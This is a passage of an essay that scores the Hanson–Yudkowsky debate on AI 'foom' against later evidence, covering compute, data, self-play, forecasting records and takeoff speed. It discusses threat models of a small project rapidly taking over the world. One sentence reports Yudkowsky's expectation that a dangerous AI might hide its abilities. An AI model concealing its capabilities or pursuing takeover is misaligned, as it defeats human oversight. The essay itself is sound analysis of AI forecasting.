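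1a3orn thought Hanson was right about this, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter disagreed, writing that the transformer's key idea was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using far more compute, along with the engineering needed to make that work. The first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy extras that later developers remove.

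The commenter bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple code and at most two new insights. Someone else in the thread linked to a prediction market on whether a simple architecture would do this before 2026. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly standard transformer released in December 2024, is a good test case. It scored about as well as the original GPT-4 on a broad exam, and training it took roughly a third of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. The commenter was therefore about right on architecture. But Meta credited the Llama 3 models' gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and many people did a great deal of detailed work to prepare the data, which is closer to Hanson's view.

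The efficiency research partly supports both men. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other changes were worth less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so the combined changes delivered a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A couple of big ideas therefore produced most of the gain, much as Yudkowsky would expect. Hanson had also allowed for this, writing on page 144 that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones.

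Small insights provide more than efficiency. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that much research on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible. Without it, the numbers inside a network can grow out of control, or the computers can run out of memory. A small-scale study of efficiency captures almost none of the value of these fixes, even though a laboratory can't train a large model without them.

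This point slightly favors Hanson, because so many people had to contribute before the big ideas worked. A stronger verdict isn't possible because neither man defined what counts as an insight, and nobody can count how many were still missing in 2011 until the work is complete.

### Human knowledge

In the Jane Street debate, Hanson illustrated the importance of accumulated knowledge by imagining that we improved the design of some humans and left them in a forest. He predicted that the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have a civilisation to draw on. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have had millions of years to pick up useful skills but still can't compete with humans because they lack the right architecture.

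In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It began by playing almost at random against itself. At each turn it searched ahead for better moves than its neural network had suggested. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves this search chose and the winner of the game, and the improved network made later searches better. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

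Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo Zero strong evidence for his side, because it surpassed human experts without using any of the Go knowledge they had built up over centuries. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but replied that humans had the same opportunity and still took centuries. By 1a3orn's account, Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. That reply is reasonable, because Hanson's claim was about minds with broad abilities and a Go program can only play Go.

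1a3orn contrasted AlphaGo Zero with two later programs, which played the more complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and wrote that neither could train without starting from human data. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which began by imitating recorded human games, but not of OpenAI's Dota 2 program. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its agent from random weights by having it play against itself. The agent beat the world champions in April 2019. People scripted which items it bought and designed rewards for partial progress, but it did not learn from human games, so Dota 2 mostly supports Yudkowsky.

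Language models are much stronger evidence for Hanson, because they have broad abilities and get most of them from human writing. To measure how much the choice of writing matters, Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 collection held pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a much larger sweep of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would help a model most. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

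But Yudkowsky also expected an AI to draw on human knowledge. He said at Jane Street that his basement AI would take a lot of information "off the Internet" and absorb it very rapidly. Hanson's argument against foom depends on human knowledge being slow to acquire as well as important. Language models learn from a large share of the public web in a training run lasting months. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, but far faster than any human education, and the text is available to any team that can afford the compute. Hanson was right that broad ability would depend on human content, but acquiring that content has been less of an obstacle than his argument required.

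A commenter in 2023 would have given Hanson this point outright, because the systems causing excitement at the time relied heavily on imitating human experts and "mostly don't make new knowledge themselves". Another argued that imitation limits how intelligent a system can become, since even a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be less intelligent than a human. This commenter thought the way past that limit was to train on data the system generates itself, as AlphaGo Zero did.

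Developers now do this on top of human text, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. To make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek started with a model that had learned from 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, then rewarded it for correct final answers without showing it any worked solutions. This second stage raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Patel and Han write that much of the progress of the last two years has come from reinforcement learning.

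AI systems now produce new knowledge. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that people can check the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

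These results support Yudkowsky on the question of human knowledge, because a system that starts from human text can evidently go beyond it. The support is only partial because in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can often check an answer without consulting the outside world, so a model can practise as fast as its hardware allows. In 2017 Yudkowsky anticipated that Hanson's side might fall back on the argument that some facts are hard to learn because they come only from experience of the world. A new proof in algebra doesn't test that argument. A good test would be whether an AI can surpass human experts in a laboratory science, where each experiment takes time.

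## Who do other assessors favour, and has foom itself been tested?

Yudkowsky believes he won. In 2021 he wrote that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in light of later events, and cited DeepMind's Go programs, which he thought had surprised people with Hanson's outlook. In another conversation that year he said that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how simple an architecture could be and still generalise, meaning handle many kinds of task it wasn't designed for.

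### Simple systems with broad abilities

This would be a large point for Yudkowsky if he had predicted it at the time. He remembers arguing in the debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars, so one architecture can cover many fields. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn reports searching the 2013 book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding that argument.

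The book does contain two related claims. Yudkowsky argued that an AI couldn't match humans at biology research without a whole mind that could also learn other jobs. He compared an AI with humanlike skill at only one job to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. But a mind with broad abilities can still be very complicated. Yudkowsky also thought that only a few insights separated the AI of the time from human level. 1a3orn replied that a few insights are enough to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated, and therefore marked the prediction "probably not made".

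Hanson's view is easier to determine. Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, quoted him as calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's by "just feeding raw data" into an elegant mathematical design. According to notes on his views by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson thinks most of the value in tools comes from specialised ones and sees no reason for intelligence to be different. He expects a mind to need many tools that are not fully general.

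Large language models come close to what Hanson called fantasy. A single network that learned mostly from ordinary writing can translate, write software and solve difficult mathematics problems. Hanson could still stress the word "just", because developers add reinforcement learning and much else after training on raw text. But they don't build a separate module for each skill.

Yudkowsky can win the surprise test here without having made the prediction. One simple network with such broad abilities would have greatly surprised a follower of Hanson and, to a lesser degree, a follower of Yudkowsky, who was surprised himself. Yudkowsky therefore deserves the point, though a smaller one than he claims. In a 2021 discussion of GPT-3 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he still doubted that anyone could simply enlarge it to 300 trillion weights, train it on 10 trillion samples and get human-level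 performance. He credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with predicting that bigger language models would keep improving.

### Other verdicts

A commenter on 1a3orn's post, probably Paul Christiano, split the credit evenly. Yudkowsky got an "obvious advantage" on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson got one on the importance of compute, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. The commenter preferred to postpone judgment on most other questions.

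In signed comments from 2022, Christiano explained why he valued Hanson's side of the debate. The debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and AI projects had since become billion-dollar efforts. He found the idea of nine people taking over "even more improbable and crazy" than it had been in 2008. He still thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had been better than Hanson's.

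Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about small teams. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and guessed that nine of them could have worked 80% as fast as all 30. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence, though he still expected many small groups to stay less than a year behind.

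Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was harsher on Yudkowsky. He argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and overconfident predictions at every stage of his career, so his estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, and later conceded that he hadn't supported the conclusion well enough. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that he was amazed anyone could think deep learning had strongly vindicated Hanson. He said researchers had abandoned small models, each built by experts for one problem, in favour of large general models that take a few dozen lines of code to describe.

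Garfinkel granted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on separate modules, but thought he was closer to the truth on compute and data. He also thought Yudkowsky had never had strong enough arguments to be confident that a team in a basement with mid-2000s computers could build a world-conquering AI.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander considered Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008 because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation. He wrote that Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress, although Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post also preferred Yudkowsky. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss large, simple neural networks, but that his other arguments could be repaired. The reviewer didn't know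 how to defend Hanson's position.

Most of these assessors agree about the individual predictions but disagree about which ones matter. Hanson does better on whether a basement team can outrun the world, which depends mostly on compute and capital, while Yudkowsky does better on what kind of machine will eventually be powerful, where generality matters more. Since foom is a claim about one project outrunning the rest, 1a3orn's emphasis on compute seems right, but the result is close enough that adding the point for generality could reverse it.

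A commenter asked both men on Twitter about the scoring, but nobody posted an answer in the thread. Hanson had restated his position earlier in 2023, in an essay quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He still expected the world economy to enter a transition lasting roughly a decade "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it might double every few months or faster.

### Is this a forecasting record?

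Jotto999 complained that people earn a forecasting record by giving probabilities for clearly defined events, which Yudkowsky rarely does. In April 2022, after forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their date for an early form of general AI about five years closer, Yudkowsky mocked them for being slow and asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. Their forecast moved by a similar amount within a month, and he claimed "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

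A commenter called artifex objected that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year move at some point in three years. In July 2022, the predicted date on one of the site's questions about general AI was June 2036. It was July 2043 that September and March 2038 some time later. Moves of that size evidently happened often and in both directions. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

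Yudkowsky has made a few proper bets. In 2022 a public registry showed two losses and no wins. He also gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against Christiano's 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. At 16%, the result surprised Yudkowsky by one bit less than it surprised Christiano:

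log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

That is a real but small success, because Christiano had said in advance that the result would be mostly noise, and Hanson took no part in the bet.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that Jotto999 applied the standard unevenly. Jotto999 wouldn't count Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes as a track record, but had shared Garfinkel's post, which relied on equally loose failures. Jotto999 answered that neither was a real record, but it was fair to point out the mistakes of someone who suggests he has been doing well. That is a reasonable way to answer a boast but a poor way to decide how far to trust someone, because a list of failures alone is as selective as a list of successes alone. 1a3orn's method of scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky from one book avoids much of this problem.

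A later review of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared predictions of this kind to astrology, because astrologers are good at writing things that people later read as having come true. If people still seriously disagree about whether a prediction succeeded, the reviewer wrote, "it might have been astrology the whole time". This criticism applies to the claim about simple architectures, since people can't agree that Yudkowsky made it, but not to Hanson's forecast that AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary writing, which was specific and turned out to be wrong.

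### Trusting ideas that have already worked

1a3orn also concluded from the debate that people should rely on abstractions that have already produced successful predictions. Hanson had argued that people can't tell a theory that explains the past from one they have unconsciously adjusted to fit it, so he preferred economic ideas that had passed real tests. He used economics to predict correctly that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread. Yudkowsky's conclusions about compute, which he drew from human evolution and skull sizes, were mostly wrong.

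This is good advice, but Hanson's record also shows its limits. He used the same kind of general reasoning about tools and wrongly concluded that intelligence would need many specialised parts. An idea can have an excellent record in economics and still not apply to minds, and someone has to judge in advance whether it does.

Alexander calls a similar problem "reference class tennis". One person compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and concludes that it will be gradual, while another compares it to the nuclear bomb, which went from impossible to city-destroying in a day, and concludes that it will be sudden. Both comparisons rest on real history. Yudkowsky's remedy was to reason directly about how self-improving AI would work, but Hanson distrusted that kind of untested theory. The debate gives modest support to Hanson's method, based on only a handful of predictions, and doesn't show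 when to make exceptions.

### What should happen before a foom?

1a3orn didn't score foom, which hasn't happened, but Yudkowsky has changed part of his account of it. When he argued with Hanson, he thought AI would need recursive self-improvement to reach human level or beyond. In 2021 he said he could now imagine developers getting there by scaling a system without it. He said ability could rise quickly "well before anything like a FOOM started", and AI might then stay at interesting but not superintelligent levels for a while.

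This concession matters because, in the original scenario, a feeble AI became overwhelmingly powerful in weeks. That can no longer happen, because the leading systems aren't feeble. By 2026, after years of improvement in public view, AI systems were settling famous conjectures. The record so far still doesn't rule out a sudden jump from a strong AI to a far stronger one.

In 2025 people argued online about whether a takeoff lasting a few years would vindicate Yudkowsky. One participant noted that language models had barely been able to reason until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold standard at the Olympiad. He or she suggested that passing human understanding within another couple of years would count as very fast. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's own definition of foom ruled out a takeoff lasting years, and cited an older example from Alexander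 in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. A former MIRI employee also remembered Yudkowsky describing a change that would take days, weeks or months.

The critics were right about the definition. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Alexander summarised Yudkowsky as expecting takeoff to last "between a few hours and a few years", depending on the starting point. That reading is more favourable to Yudkowsky, but it makes his forecast much harder to distinguish from those of his opponents.

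Christiano offered a clearer way to distinguish them. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%:

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.19

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the end. He thought regulators would delay useful products such as self-driving cars, and that a dangerous AI might hide its abilities. He also expected important thresholds, which Alexander illustrates with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything.

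Years of 19% growth would be strong evidence for Christiano, whose view of the period before takeoff is close to Hanson's. But ordinary growth fits both sides until very late, so each year without a foom is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. For example, if a follower of his had given foom a 5% chance in each year from 2024 to 2026 (an invented figure), the chance of three years without one would have been 0.95³, or about 86%, which is only 0.22 bits of surprise.

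Investment and revenue provide slightly better evidence, since a secret project in a basement would have no sales. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought Christiano looked mildly better than Yudkowsky because Christiano had predicted more revenue and investment before advanced AI, and some of this had already arrived. But the participant found the two hard to compare, because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

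### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Christiano also predicted that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it, which seems to be happening. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reluctantly concluded in *Automating AI Research* that developers would soon automate AI research end to end, and that what followed would be almost impossible to forecast.

In 2023 Habryka thought AI coding tools might soon let a well-organised small team beat much larger companies. Christiano had already argued that a team that tripled its productivity with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would fit Hanson's story better than Yudkowsky's. Developers were selling such tools to everyone rather than keeping them for themselves.

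Such tools have a limited effect while people still do much of the work. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 25%, research goes only 1.33 times as fast, which could easily go unnoticed. At 90% it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, and a small early speed-up is weak evidence of what full automation would do. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI also takes time to work and experiments need compute.

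Even fully automating AI research and development might not lead to foom. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but argues that this automation isn't enough for superintelligence. A system could become extremely good at improving AI without becoming equally good at everything else.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

So far no project has a large lead over the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in the same month. DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first. Christiano noticed the same pattern in 2022, writing in the comments under Jotto999's post that many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches and differed mainly in how much money each was willing to bet. The real gaps may be wider than they appear, because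 laboratories don't release every model. For example, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture came from an internal model.

This is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone AI in a basement. But the same delay can mean a much larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. Using Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms and data improve about tenfold a year, a four-month delay like DeepSeek's leaves a follower 2.2 times less efficient:

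10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

If automated research compressed ten years of such progress into one, the same four-month lag would make the follower about 2,000 times less efficient than the leader. Hanson would expect rivals to shorten the lag by copying faster, while Yudkowsky would expect them to fall too far behind to catch up.
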